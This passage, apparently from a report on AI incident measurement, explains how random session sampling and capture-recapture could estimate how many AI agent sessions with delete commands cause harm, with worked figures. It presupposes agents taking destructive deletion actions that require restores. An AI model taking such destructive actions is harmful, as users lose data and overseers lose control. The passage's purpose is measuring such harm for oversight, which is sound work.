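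Reviewing a random sample of sessions would help most in estimating total harm, because the sample would not depend on which incidents were publicized. If reviewers checked 3,000 sessions with delete commands and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Across 5 million such sessions a year, that would allow up to 5,000 harmful incidents. Reviewers could find more of the serious cases by also checking every session followed by a restore request.

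A random sample of sessions would also make capture-recapture workable. If reviewers found 40 harmful incidents in the sample, and two of them were among 200 incidents already in public databases, the estimated total would be 200 × 40 / 2, or 4,000. With only two matches, the plausible range is very wide, from about 1,200 to 33,000, but reviewers could narrow it by checking more sessions.
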